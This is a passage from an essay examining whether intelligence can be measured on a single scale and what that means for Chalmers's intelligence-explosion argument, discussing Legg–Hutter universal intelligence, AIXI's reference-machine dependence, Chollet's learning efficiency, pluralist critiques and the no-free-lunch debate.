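Such a swap is possible because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, the language is set by a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Changing the reference machine changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. That constant is harmless for many purposes, but a change of 10 bits multiplies or divides a weight by 1,024, and a change of only 2 bits was enough to reverse the ranking of A and B. Changing the reference machine is therefore different from changing units, such as from Celsius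 to Fahrenheit, which never affects which of two days is warmer.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how serious the problem is by studying AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It has the highest possible Υ by construction, provided that the same reference machine defines both AIXI and the measure.

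Their simplest proof uses an environment that never gives any reward if the agent makes the same first move as AIXI, and gives the maximum reward forever if it makes any other. A reference machine exists that assigns this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. Measured with that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every agent that makes a different first move scores at least 0.999.

A second proof uses an environment that gives zero reward forever after any departure from a chosen policy. If this environment has enough weight, AIXI follows the policy unless the policy's expected reward is close to zero. So for every policy a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which that policy comes as close as one likes to the top score. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

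The fixed number of bits offers more protection against a bad starting assumption when the task is only to predict. A predictor sees the right answer after every guess, so the assumption causes a limited number of mistakes. But an agent that avoids an action because it wrongly expects a disaster never finds out that it was wrong.

Dropping the weights does not help either. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. For any agent, there are environments that reward it well and other agents badly. So one agent can dominate another only within a narrower set of environments, which someone has to choose.

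### Looking for a natural machine

The reference machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. The obvious reply is to allow only natural ones. Legg and Hutter had suggested using a simple reference machine in 2007, and they expected, but did not prove, that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents.

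It is hard to say what makes a machine natural. The physicist Markus Müller tried giving more weight to machines that others can simulate with short programs and looked for stable weights, but found that none exist. Another option is to accept only machines whose translation programs to and from some standard machine are short. As Leike and Hutter point out, this still requires choosing the standard machine. It also may not exclude the troublesome machines. By their figures, a machine that keeps AIXI following a policy whenever the policy's expected reward exceeds about a thousandth needs only 10 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The program that translates in the other direction is also short if the policy is simple.

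A third proposal, from the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, is to leave out all environments below some level of complexity, because the simplest ones depend most on the choice of machine. Someone must then choose the level, and a test without simple environments cannot measure agents of low intelligence.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simplicity, as a basis for the definition. Some critics go further and think every weighting of tasks is arbitrary.

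A defender of this view could accept that intelligence is relative to a reference machine and always use the same one. Every agent would then have a definite Υ, and people could ask how Υ changes from one generation of AI systems to the next. But the defender would need a reason to care more about these values than about those from another reference machine that ranks the same agents differently.

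### A ceiling on intelligence

Even with a fixed reference machine, nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find the length of the shortest program for every environment. Some shorter candidates may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever finish. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, although they can only check for some of them.

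Υ has a maximum, the score of AIXI, which is less than 1. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a response to Chalmers, Hutter (2012) says that "at face value" this maximum would make an intelligence explosion impossible. He gives the example of a world that consists only of noughts and crosses. The game has a perfect strategy that is easy to learn, and no agent can play more intelligently than that, however fast it runs. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching to the end of the game would take more computing than is available, so programs only get closer to it.

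Hutter qualifies the face-value reading. He notes that the rescaling described earlier, which scores chess programs by 1 divided by their distance from the maximum, would remove the ceiling. He thinks the original scale is more plausible, because a program that scores 0.001 more than another seems only slightly more intelligent. But he adds that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage in Υ might decide who survives or gains power, much as split seconds decide races.

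A maximum rules out infinite intelligence but not a rapid rise to far above the human level, which is what an intelligence explosion means here. Whether such a rise is possible depends on how far people are below the maximum, which nobody knows. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score very highly on this scale compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. Hutter doubts that people are already near the maximum but says he cannot exclude it.

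How far machines could exceed people also depends on where the scale has its zero. Leike and Hutter mention a convention under which an agent that acts at random scores exactly 1/2. If people do better than random, no machine could then score twice as high as a person, let alone a hundred times as high, which is the example Chalmers used. But if we measure from the random agent's score, a person who scores 0.501 is only 0.001 above it, and the highest possible score could be almost 500 times as far above it. Υ is a precise number, but it does not determine what "a hundred times as intelligent" means.

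Hutter also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion. If a simulated society and its surroundings sped up at the same rate, its members would notice no change, but people outside would see activity too fast to follow. He predicts that this century may see a technological explosion that deserves to be called a singularity, and that it would certainly involve a speed explosion but not necessarily an intelligence explosion.

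The weights raise a further problem for the explosion argument, which concerns one activity, designing AI systems, in one complicated world. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight of less than 10⁻³⁰, and a realistic simulation of AI research would surely take far more bits, so perfect performance in it would add almost nothing to Υ. An agent that is good at AI research will probably be good at many simpler things too, and its Υ may be high for that reason, but this would be a result of how abilities correlate, not a consequence of the definition. An agent with a higher Υ can also be worse at a particular task. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that AIXI would be a worse driver than Google's self-driving system, which starts with considerable knowledge about roads on Earth.

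### From a definition to a test

Legg and Veness concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that it is "not straightforward" to build a practical test from Υ. José Hernández-Orallo and the computer scientist David Dowe had already listed many of the obstacles in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010). They calculated that roughly 16 environments, those with a complexity of 4 bits or less, would account for about 95 per cent of the weight, so the score would depend almost entirely on trivial tasks. Many of these tasks would also be useless for a test, because they give the same reward whatever the agent does.

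They proposed several repairs:

- At every point in an environment, the agent's actions must still be able to affect its later rewards.
- Rewards run from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must average 0.
- The complexity of an environment includes the time its program takes to respond, which makes complexity computable.
- The test starts with easy environments and short sessions, then adapts to the agent's performance.

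Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call such a test an anytime test because an examiner could stop it at any moment and have a rough score, which would become more accurate with more time. Legg and Hutter leave efficiency out of intelligence, arguing that nobody would think a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that if speed does not matter, a program that blindly tries every possibility could count as intelligent.

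A year later, they and three colleagues tested a simplified version that left out speed and did not adapt (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011, *Comparing humans and AI agents*). They gave it to 20 students and staff from a university department and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of how much reward each action has led to in each situation. Each test had seven environments, each with three to nine connected cells. Two characters called Good and Evil moved around the cells in repeating patterns, Good leaving positive rewards and Evil negative ones. The player had to work out which was which and learn to follow Good. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, so that the images would not reveal which character was Evil. They had 20 moves in the smallest environment and 80 in the largest, 350 in all.

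People averaged a reward of 0.237 per move and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both did worse as the patterns became more complex, with correlations between complexity and reward of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was probably not general enough, rather than that Q-learning is as intelligent as a university researcher. They had tuned the algorithm by trying 400 combinations of settings on similar environments, but they thought the main fault might lie in the choice of environments. Favouring simple patterns left no place for abilities people excel at, such as building on earlier knowledge and dealing with others. They suggested giving more weight to environments that call for these abilities. They also warned that a test that works separately for humans and for machines may fail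 to place both on one scale.

The experiment is weak evidence against Υ itself. It had few participants, its environments came from a much narrower class than all computable ones, and the lack of a significant difference does not show that two groups are equal. It may be more telling that the researchers rejected the result largely because they already believed that Q-learning is not very intelligent. Checking a new test against existing opinions is reasonable, and early users of Binet's test checked it against those of teachers. But if people correct a measure until it agrees with their judgement of humans and machines, they cannot yet use it to overrule that judgement, and its weights come to reflect what humans happen to be good at.

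### Learning efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses the idea as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire them.

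Suppose two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same standard at a new game, one after 1,000 practice games and the other after a million. Chollet would call the first more intelligent. Legg and Hutter would usually agree, because the faster learner starts earning rewards earlier. They disagree with Chollet about built-in knowledge. Legg and Hutter say they would count an agent as highly intelligent even if it used an impossibly large table listing the right action for every situation in a huge range of environments, since they only care how well it performs. For Chollet, the table shows great skill but hardly any intelligence, because whoever compiled it had already worked out the right actions. The same disagreement arises over whether a child who learns quickly is more intelligent than an adult who knows more.

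Chollet holds that any measure of intelligence applies only to some range of tasks, and he gives up on measuring every possible agent on one scale. He thinks researchers should compare general AI with human intelligence, with both starting from similar basic knowledge, and he designed the ARC-AGI puzzles for this comparison. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is sympathetic to Chollet's definition but doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence.

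### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, suggested a third quantity in a 2008 blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power*. He ranks the possible outcomes of a situation by how much the agent prefers them, then finds what fraction are at least as good as the one the agent brought about. The smaller the fraction, the more optimization power the agent has shown. Yudkowsky measures this power in bits, where each bit halves the fraction. Achieving the best of 1,024 equally weighted outcomes takes 10 bits, and achieving one of the best 32 takes 5. He treats intelligence as this power relative to the resources used, so an agent that reaches the same outcome with less time or computing is more intelligent.

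Optimization power is easy to calculate for a small puzzle and can be applied to agents that don't resemble humans, but it depends on the list of possible outcomes. If someone adds another 1,024 outcomes, all worse than the one achieved, the same result scores 11 bits instead of 10. Bits are also logarithms, so the problem of choosing a scale returns. Going from 10 to 20 bits doubles the score but means hitting a target about a thousand times smaller.

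Suppose a machine designs a successor that differs from it in only one way. Whether the successor is more intelligent depends on the definition of intelligence.

| What changes in the successor | Legg–Hutter score | Chollet's efficiency | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|
| It starts with ready-made answers to many more tasks | Rises | Does not rise | Rises |
| It masters the same tasks with a tenth of the practice | Rises, because rewards come sooner | Rises | Same, if the final outcome is the same |
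| It takes the same actions with a tenth of the computing | Same | Same | Same, but ten times as much per unit of computing |

The last row matters for the explosion argument because a machine that needs a tenth of the computing can run as ten copies on the same hardware, and ten copies may well design the next machine sooner than one. AI research could speed up in this way without any machine becoming more intelligent by either Legg and Hutter's definition or Chollet's.

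## The view that intelligence has no single scale

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) defines intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. The broader the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. Legg and Hutter add up an agent's results to get one number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this requires arbitrary choices about which goals and environments count, and by how much. People who share this view can be called pluralists, because they think intelligence consists of many abilities that do not add up to a single amount.

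If pluralists are right, the explosion argument has a problem regardless of how fast machines improve. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a graph of exponential growth needs a quantity on its vertical axis. That quantity cannot be intelligence if systems cannot be ranked by intelligence.

### The linear model

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against what they call the linear model, which holds that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. On this model, AI advances from narrow systems such as chess programs, through general intelligence at about the human level, to superintelligence. They find the model in the work of the futurist Ray Kurzweil and in *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom placed the best AI of 2014 far below humans "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability" and expected AI to match them later.

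The philosopher Vincent Müller had made a similar criticism in the 2020 version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*. He wrote that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to assume that intelligence has one dimension and that intelligent agents form a total order. In a total order, any two agents can be compared, and if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C.

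The charge is only partly fair to Bostrom. He does have to compare systems with different strengths when he talks about parity. But he defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and we can recognise a system that is ahead in nearly every domain without ranking every other pair of agents.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to using the human level as a marker on the scale for three reasons. It has shifted before, when people stopped treating chess as a pinnacle of intellect once machines had mastered it. It is vague, because nobody has said how to weigh a system's strengths against its weaknesses. It is also hard to justify, because apes presumably have general intelligence too, so choosing humans as the standard instead needs an explanation.

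More fundamentally, the abilities may not belong together. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing and seems to require intelligence, but it may have little in common with solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out of a measure of intelligence would exclude a large part of most people's thinking, while including it requires deciding how much weight to give it.

### Three tasks and their weights

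Suppose a person and a machine take tests of three types of task.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Equal weights | Weights of 60, 20 and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 90 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 72 |
| Machine | 40 | 95 | 70 | 68 | 57 |

The machine scores higher overall if the three tasks have equal weights, and the person scores higher if the first task counts for 60 per cent. If the other two tasks share the remaining weight equally, the person overtakes the machine when the first task's weight reaches about 43 per cent. The test scores do not show whether the weight should be above or below that figure.

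Even equal weights reflect a choice, because the result depends on how the tasks are divided. If an examiner splits the first task into three subtypes, making five types in all, and the person scores 90 and the machine 40 on each subtype, equal weights give the person 72 and the machine 57, the same as in the last column. This is why Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to the list of tasks as well as to the weights. They say that if one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another model that is about as plausible will always give a very different result. Anyone who combines scores this way also assumes that a point on one test is worth the same as a point on another.

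The usual reply is that the weights given to different abilities matter less when the abilities are correlated. Suppose many systems take three tests whose scores vary by the same amount. One examiner gives 60 per cent of the weight to the first test, another gives 60 per cent to the third, and both give 20 per cent to each of the remaining tests. If the three abilities are uncorrelated, the two examiners' overall scores correlate at 0.64. If every pair of abilities correlates at 0.8, the overall scores correlate at 0.96, and the examiners will seldom disagree much about the ranking.

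Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept the principle behind this reply. They say a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations are weak, so the force of their argument depends partly on how strong the correlations turn out to be. But strong correlations among people and among machines would not settle how the two groups compare. If people tend to be better at the first task and machines at the third, the examiners could agree on the ranking within each group and still disagree about whether the best machine outranks the best person.

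Weights also matter less when one system is ahead almost everywhere. For example, a person might score 30 on arithmetic and 60 on each of 99 other types of task, while a calculator scores 100 on arithmetic and 0 on everything else. The calculator gets the higher overall score only if arithmetic has more than 46 per cent of the total weight. Someone could choose that weight, but it would be very strange to call the result a measure of general intelligence.

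Chilson and Schwitzgebel seem to agree about such cases. They say that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people by "almost any plausible metric of narrowness". This compares the generality of very different systems without requiring a single correct weighting. So the weighting problem shows that many pairs of systems have no definite order, but not that all pairs lack one.

### Savant systems and strange intelligence

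Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" for AI that far exceeds people in some areas and falls well below them in others. She includes chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are more general than a chess program but have struggled with tasks adults find basic, such as counting. Particular failures often disappear in the next model, so the better evidence for her view is that new models keep combining strengths and weaknesses in ways that people do not.

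On the linear model, a system must pass through the human level before it reaches superintelligence. Schneider points out that even then, the system need not resemble a human when it reaches that level, because it might make up for weaknesses in one area with superhuman strengths in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that either the human level or superintelligence is a well-defined point on a scale. On either view, anyone who expects humanlike AI to arrive first, as a warning of superintelligence, could miss what is happening.

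This is a problem for the first premise of Chalmers's argument, that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. If the machine in the table is a fair example, there may be no fact about whether the premise has come true. But a savant system could still be very good at designing AI, and Schneider's view doesn't rule out its designing a better system.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel replace the old categories with familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it is like ours. It is outwardly familiar if it behaves as people do on tasks that require intelligence, and inwardly familiar if similar mental processes produce the behaviour. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's. AI is stranger than either, because dogs and octopuses, like us, evolved, have bodies and need to find food. Chilson and Schwitzgebel openly use humans as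 the reference point, but only to measure similarity, not to rank intelligences.

Their main example is the adversarial image, a picture altered so slightly that people see no difference, but an image-recognition program now mislabels it. Critics have concluded that such programs never learned what the objects are. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggests another explanation, because it found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone but which nobody treats as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

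This part of the pluralist case is persuasive, and it counts against some sceptics about AI as well as some enthusiasts. If a system can be strong in some abilities and weak in others, a mistake that no child would make shows only a weakness in one ability. It might show that the system was below a child's level overall if intelligence were a single quantity. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test is little evidence of what else a machine can do, as Legg and Hutter also argued.

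### Squirrels, bats and trade-offs

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for *Wired*, the writer Kevin Kelly (2017) puts the pluralist case more strongly. He says "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept" because intelligence is not a single dimension. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a gorilla, a parrot, an octopus and a dolphin, and says no science supports any such order, although zoologists have found remarkable differences in how these animals think. Kelly compares the supposed ladder of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, in which fish lead up to reptiles, mammals and then humans. Biologists now draw a branching tree, and every living species, including bacteria, has been evolving for equally long.

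Kelly's best-known example is that a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns. He gives no source for the figure, but the argument does not depend on it. Bostrom himself noted that bats interpret sonar better than people do, and one such case is enough to show that humans are not better than every animal at everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that skills correlate poorly across species because each species evolved for its own surroundings, though they give no figures.

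Neither point shows that "smarter than" is meaningless. People can agree that a gorilla is more intelligent than a clam without being able to place a parrot relative to a dolphin. Mathematicians call a ranking like this, which orders only some pairs, a partial order. Kelly's list of eight animals leaves out the easy comparisons.

Kelly also predicts that no single AI will ever do everything better than people. This doesn't follow from the claim that intelligence has many dimensions, because one system could be ahead on all of them. Kelly therefore needs a second argument, which he takes from engineering. He argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. He compares AI to the machines of the industrial revolution, which as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, although no one machine beats an average person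 at every physical task.

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay replying to Kelly, argues that the trade-offs that constrain human thinking do not limit artificial minds in the same way. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on the energy from food, whereas a company can add more computers. It is also unclear what these trade-offs rule out, since a general system that loses to the best chess program and the best translation program might still beat every human at both tasks. If the system can call on those two programs, it can also match their performance.

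### No free lunch

Some pluralists claim to have a mathematical proof that general intelligence is impossible. It relies on the "no free lunch" theorem for search problems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, every method, including random guessing, does equally well on average if all possible problems count equally.

Tossing a coin three times shows why. There are eight possible sequences of heads and tails. Suppose a program is given the first two results and has to predict the third. After two heads, the third toss is heads in one sequence and tails in another, and the same is true after every other pair of results. Any rule for predicting the third toss is therefore right in four of the eight sequences. If all eight are equally likely, predicting "the same as last time" does no better than predicting "the opposite of last time".

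François Chollet, who later defined intelligence as learning efficiency, used the theorem in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that a problem-solving method can be understood only in relation to a specific problem, so there is no such thing as general intelligence. An octopus's intelligence is specialised for being an octopus, and a human's for being human. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days.

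Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published on MIRI's website. He argues that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds with and without patterns, but the real world is full of patterns. If all sequences were equally likely, a coin that had landed heads a thousand times in a row would be as likely to land tails as heads on the next flip, yet nobody who saw that run would bet on tails at even odds.

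He then compares several ways of predicting a coin that may be biased:

- One program always gives heads a 73 per cent chance. This is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and terrible for one that comes up heads 7 per cent of the time.
- Laplace's rule of succession starts with no opinion about the bias. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After four heads and no tails, that is 5/6. Within a couple of hundred tosses it does almost as well as the first program on the 73 per cent coin, and it can learn the 7 per cent coin too.
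- A person can also spot a repeating pattern, such as one head followed by two tails. Laplace's rule would only learn that heads comes up a third of the time.

Each predictor works in a wider range of worlds than the one before. If the tosses are perfectly random, looking for a pattern does little harm to any predictor's accuracy. Yudkowsky concludes that some methods are more general than others in the kind of world we live in. Neither people nor octopuses evolved to walk on the Moon, but only people can, because the laws of nature they learned on Earth also hold there.

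This is a good answer to the theorem, which supports pluralism only if the problems machines face are a uniform sample of all possible problems. But it does not produce the scale that pluralists say is missing. Yudkowsky claims only an informal ordering, for large enough differences. He also chose examples in which each predictor can do nearly everything the previous one can, which is not true of the person and the machine in the table. Even in his list, a person without pen and paper might estimate a coin's bias from 225 tosses less accurately than Laplace's formula would. Bad starting assumptions also do less harm to a program that only predicts than to one that has to act, as Leike and Hutter's results showed.

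Chollet's second argument does not use the theorem. In a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says a brain is one part of a larger system that includes the body, other people and culture. On this view, civilisation stores most human intelligence. His evidence includes children who grew up in the wild and never acquired language. If he is right, the Moon landing was not the achievement of a human brain, and comparing human brains with octopus brains does not explain it.

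Yudkowsky answers with the example of Go. People built up their knowledge of the game over many generations, but the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after three days of playing against itself, without learning from any human games. This shows that a machine can sometimes replace a culture's stored knowledge very quickly, but it is less clear how far the example extends. Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, so a computer can play millions of games without outside data, whereas medicine and physics need experiments, many of which take months or years.

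### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, made the same argument on a podcast in December 2025. He said there is no such thing as general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. People use the term to mean human-level intelligence, he said, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, at which "we suck" because we cannot hold enough possible moves in memory.

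Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he said the brain is approximately a Turing machine, the idealised computer that can run any program, so its architecture could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought LeCun had drawn the wrong lesson from chess. He found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

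Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors responded with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which argues that humans have neither general nor universal intelligence. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The paper argues that we feel general because we cannot see our own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

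The fraction is tiny. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 possible combinations, and the number of rules that give a yes or no answer to every combination is 2 to the power of 1,024, which has 309 digits. But almost all of these rules are patternless lists of answers that nobody would need to learn. Counting every rule equally repeats the assumption that makes the no-free-lunch theorem a poor guide to the real world.

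Hassabis's argument doesn't supply a scale of intelligence either. With unlimited time and memory, a laptop and a supercomputer can compute exactly the same things, so this theoretical ability can't explain why one mind is more intelligent than another. Much of the dispute is about whether "general" should mean what a system could learn in principle or what it can do within practical limits, and only the second meaning allows useful comparisons.

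Goldfeder and colleagues still allow some comparison. They want to replace the goal of artificial general intelligence with AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. To exclude an endless supply of pointless tasks, they count only those that have "utility", but they leave others to define the term. So they face the weighting problem again, since a system that learns languages quickly and chemistry slowly will rank differently depending on which is more useful.

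### Larger than a human

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), published on April Fools' Day, offers seven proofs that no machine will ever be larger than a person. The second is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning. It could refer to height, volume, weight, or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. People vary on all of these, and nobody has said which one matters. On this argument, any future machine will be larger than humans on some measures and smaller on others, just as machines are today.

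The parody's proof has the same form as Kelly's argument, and a cargo ship is a counterexample to it. The ship is larger than a person on every measure anyone would use, so the comparison doesn't depend on which measure we choose. A lamp post is harder to compare with a person because it is taller but much thinner. The parody shows that a property can have many measures and still allow clear comparisons.

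Comparing intelligence to size can't show that the two behave in the same way. If an object grows without changing shape, geometry guarantees that its height, surface area and volume all increase. No such law connects skill at chess with skill at conversation, so finding out whether machines' abilities rise together requires testing them. Even for size, how much larger one object is than another depends on the measure. An object with 100 times the volume of another of the same shape is only about 4.6 times as tall. People can say that a ship is larger than a person without choosing a measure, but they need one to say how many times as large it is.

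*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a post in the newsletter AGI Friday, uses the parody to dismiss the pluralist objection as a quibble. It defines artificial general intelligence as the point at which people can no longer find any way in which AI is less capable than they are. That point may be hard to date exactly, just as nobody can name the day a growing child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee. The post concedes that adult humans do not beat chimpanzees at everything, but argues that humans can irrigate deserts, eradicate diseases and drive a car on the Moon, and that chimpanzees survive because humans allow them to.

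Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a similar answer in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website for their book about the danger of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that intelligence is not a scalar, meaning a quantity that a single number can express. They also accept that more computing power may not always produce a smarter AI, and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. But they say there is a "clear and qualitative gap" between humans and chimpanzees, and that a similar gap could open between AI and humans.

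This answer keeps enough of the ranking to support their warning, and the pluralist arguments do little to weaken it. But it gives up much of what other versions of the explosion argument rely on. A qualitative gap has no size, so nobody can use it to check whether a machine meets Chalmers's definition of superintelligence or whether progress is speeding up. The comparison with chimpanzees is also open to Chollet's objection, because humans reached the Moon with knowledge accumulated over many generations.

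The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, whose conversations with the newsletter's author helped shape the post, still disagrees with part of it. He thinks that however skilled AI systems become, they will keep doing some things that look incredibly stupid and really are bad for them. They may learn to avoid such situations, just as people learn to turn on the light before entering a dark room, but a system that attempts something really big will run into some tasks it does very badly. He still sees a danger to humanity, but he expects any catastrophe to look stranger than the usual story, in which the AI smoothly solves every problem it meets.

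## The view that the argument needs no measure of intelligence

When Chalmers presented his argument at the City University of New York in 2009, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci objected that intelligence is very hard to define and even harder to measure, and that nobody could tell AI from AI+ or AI++ without a quantitative measure of it. By Pigliucci's account, Chalmers replied that the argument depended only on a quantity he called G, not on intelligence, and conceded that the details needed more work. Pigliucci questioned how an argument about AI could not depend on intelligence.

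Not every step of the argument needs as much as Pigliucci asked for, since a ranking is enough to tell AI from AI+. But AI++ requires more, and pluralists doubt that there is even a ranking. When Chalmers published the argument, he addressed these worries in a section called "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence". He compares systems by specific abilities, such as programming, which may be comparable even if there is no single property of intelligence.

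### A self-amplifying capacity

The new version of the argument makes three assumptions:

- There is a self-amplifying ability, G. An increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have G.
- People can create systems with more G than they have themselves.
- There is another ability, H, that people care about, and a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H.

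In the original argument, intelligence was both G and H. Chalmers suggests programming ability for G and some specific reasoning ability for H. He includes H because the abilities that make an explosion important, such as doing science, making weapons or bringing about peace, mostly do not amplify themselves. Skill at making peace, for example, gives no special ability to produce better peacemakers. Such abilities will explode only if they increase along with a self-amplifying ability, G.

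Chalmers then makes the assumptions precise. A parameter is a rule that gives every cognitive system a positive number, and it measures an ability if a higher number always means more of that ability. For any system x, G′(x) is the highest value of G among the systems that x could create. He also defines two ways in which one parameter can track another:

- G strictly tracks G′ if, whenever one system has more G than another, its G′ is higher by at least the same ratio. If one programmer has 1.5 times the G of another, the best system the first could create must have at least 1.5 times the G of the best system the second could create.
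- G loosely tracks H if, for any level of H, there is a level of G above which every system exceeds that level of H. H can lag far behind. Even if each extra point of H takes ten times as much G as the last, H will eventually pass any level.

Suppose that G is programming ability, that human programmers score 1, and that the best programmer they could build would score 1.1. The derivation then goes as follows:

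1. Absent defeaters, people build the best system they can, AI₁, which scores 1.1. The ratio of its score to theirs, δ, is 1.1.
2. AI₁ has δ times as much G as people have. By strict tracking, the best system it could create must score at least δ times as high as the best that people could create. This is 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.21.
3. AI₁ therefore builds AI₂, which scores at least 1.21.
4. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and to every later system. The nth system scores at least 1.1ⁿ, so G eventually passes any level.
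5. G loosely tracks H, so H eventually passes any level too.

The derivation is valid and does not mention intelligence. Chalmers also shows that some of its assumptions can be weaker. For example, G does not have to track H if it tracks the ability to create systems with H. Skilled AI designers may be no happier than anyone else but better at creating happy systems, so happiness could still explode if they chose to create them. Alternatively, high values of G and H together might lead to higher values of each. The process also doesn't have to continue forever. If G rises by 10 per cent per generation and a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G, 73 generations are enough.

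Hutter mostly agreed with this analysis, but observed that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" the problem of saying what intelligence is. He thought the drawback was that the argument leaves open what a society of ultra-intelligent beings would be like.

Replacing intelligence with another ability in the argument is easy, but showing that the new ability amplifies itself is much harder. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield objected that intelligence is a matter of understanding, not just of processing information. Chalmers replied that the argument works equally well for understanding, because systems with greater understanding will be able to create systems with greater understanding still. That claim may be true, but it needs its own evidence. Chalmers himself doubted that the ability to teach amplifies itself in this way.

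Thorstad tried the substitution on Chalmers's main example, the comparison between Turing and an average person. If G is the ability to design systems, the example must show that a small advantage in design ability led to a large advantage in the design ability of the system designed. But it is not obvious that Turing's computers could design anything. The example may show how much a good designer can achieve, but it provides little evidence about G′.

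### The ratios that remain

Chalmers's definition of measuring an ability requires only that the numbers be in the right order. But strict tracking compares ratios, which can change when the numbers are rescaled, even if their order stays the same. The table repeats the example and adds a second scale, which is 1 plus the natural logarithm of each score.

| | G | G′ | 1 + ln G | 1 + ln G′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
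| People | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.095 |
| AI₁ | 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.095 | 1.191 |
| AI₁'s score divided by people's | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.095 | 1.087 |

Strict tracking holds on the first scale, where the two ratios are equal, but fails on the second, where 1.087 is less than 1.095. The same people build the same machines in both cases, and both scales rank programmers in the same order. Scores on the second scale still grow without limit, though they take 1,039 generations to reach 100, compared with 49 on the first. So the conclusion that G will pass any level is true on both scales, but the premise Chalmers uses to prove it is true only on the first.

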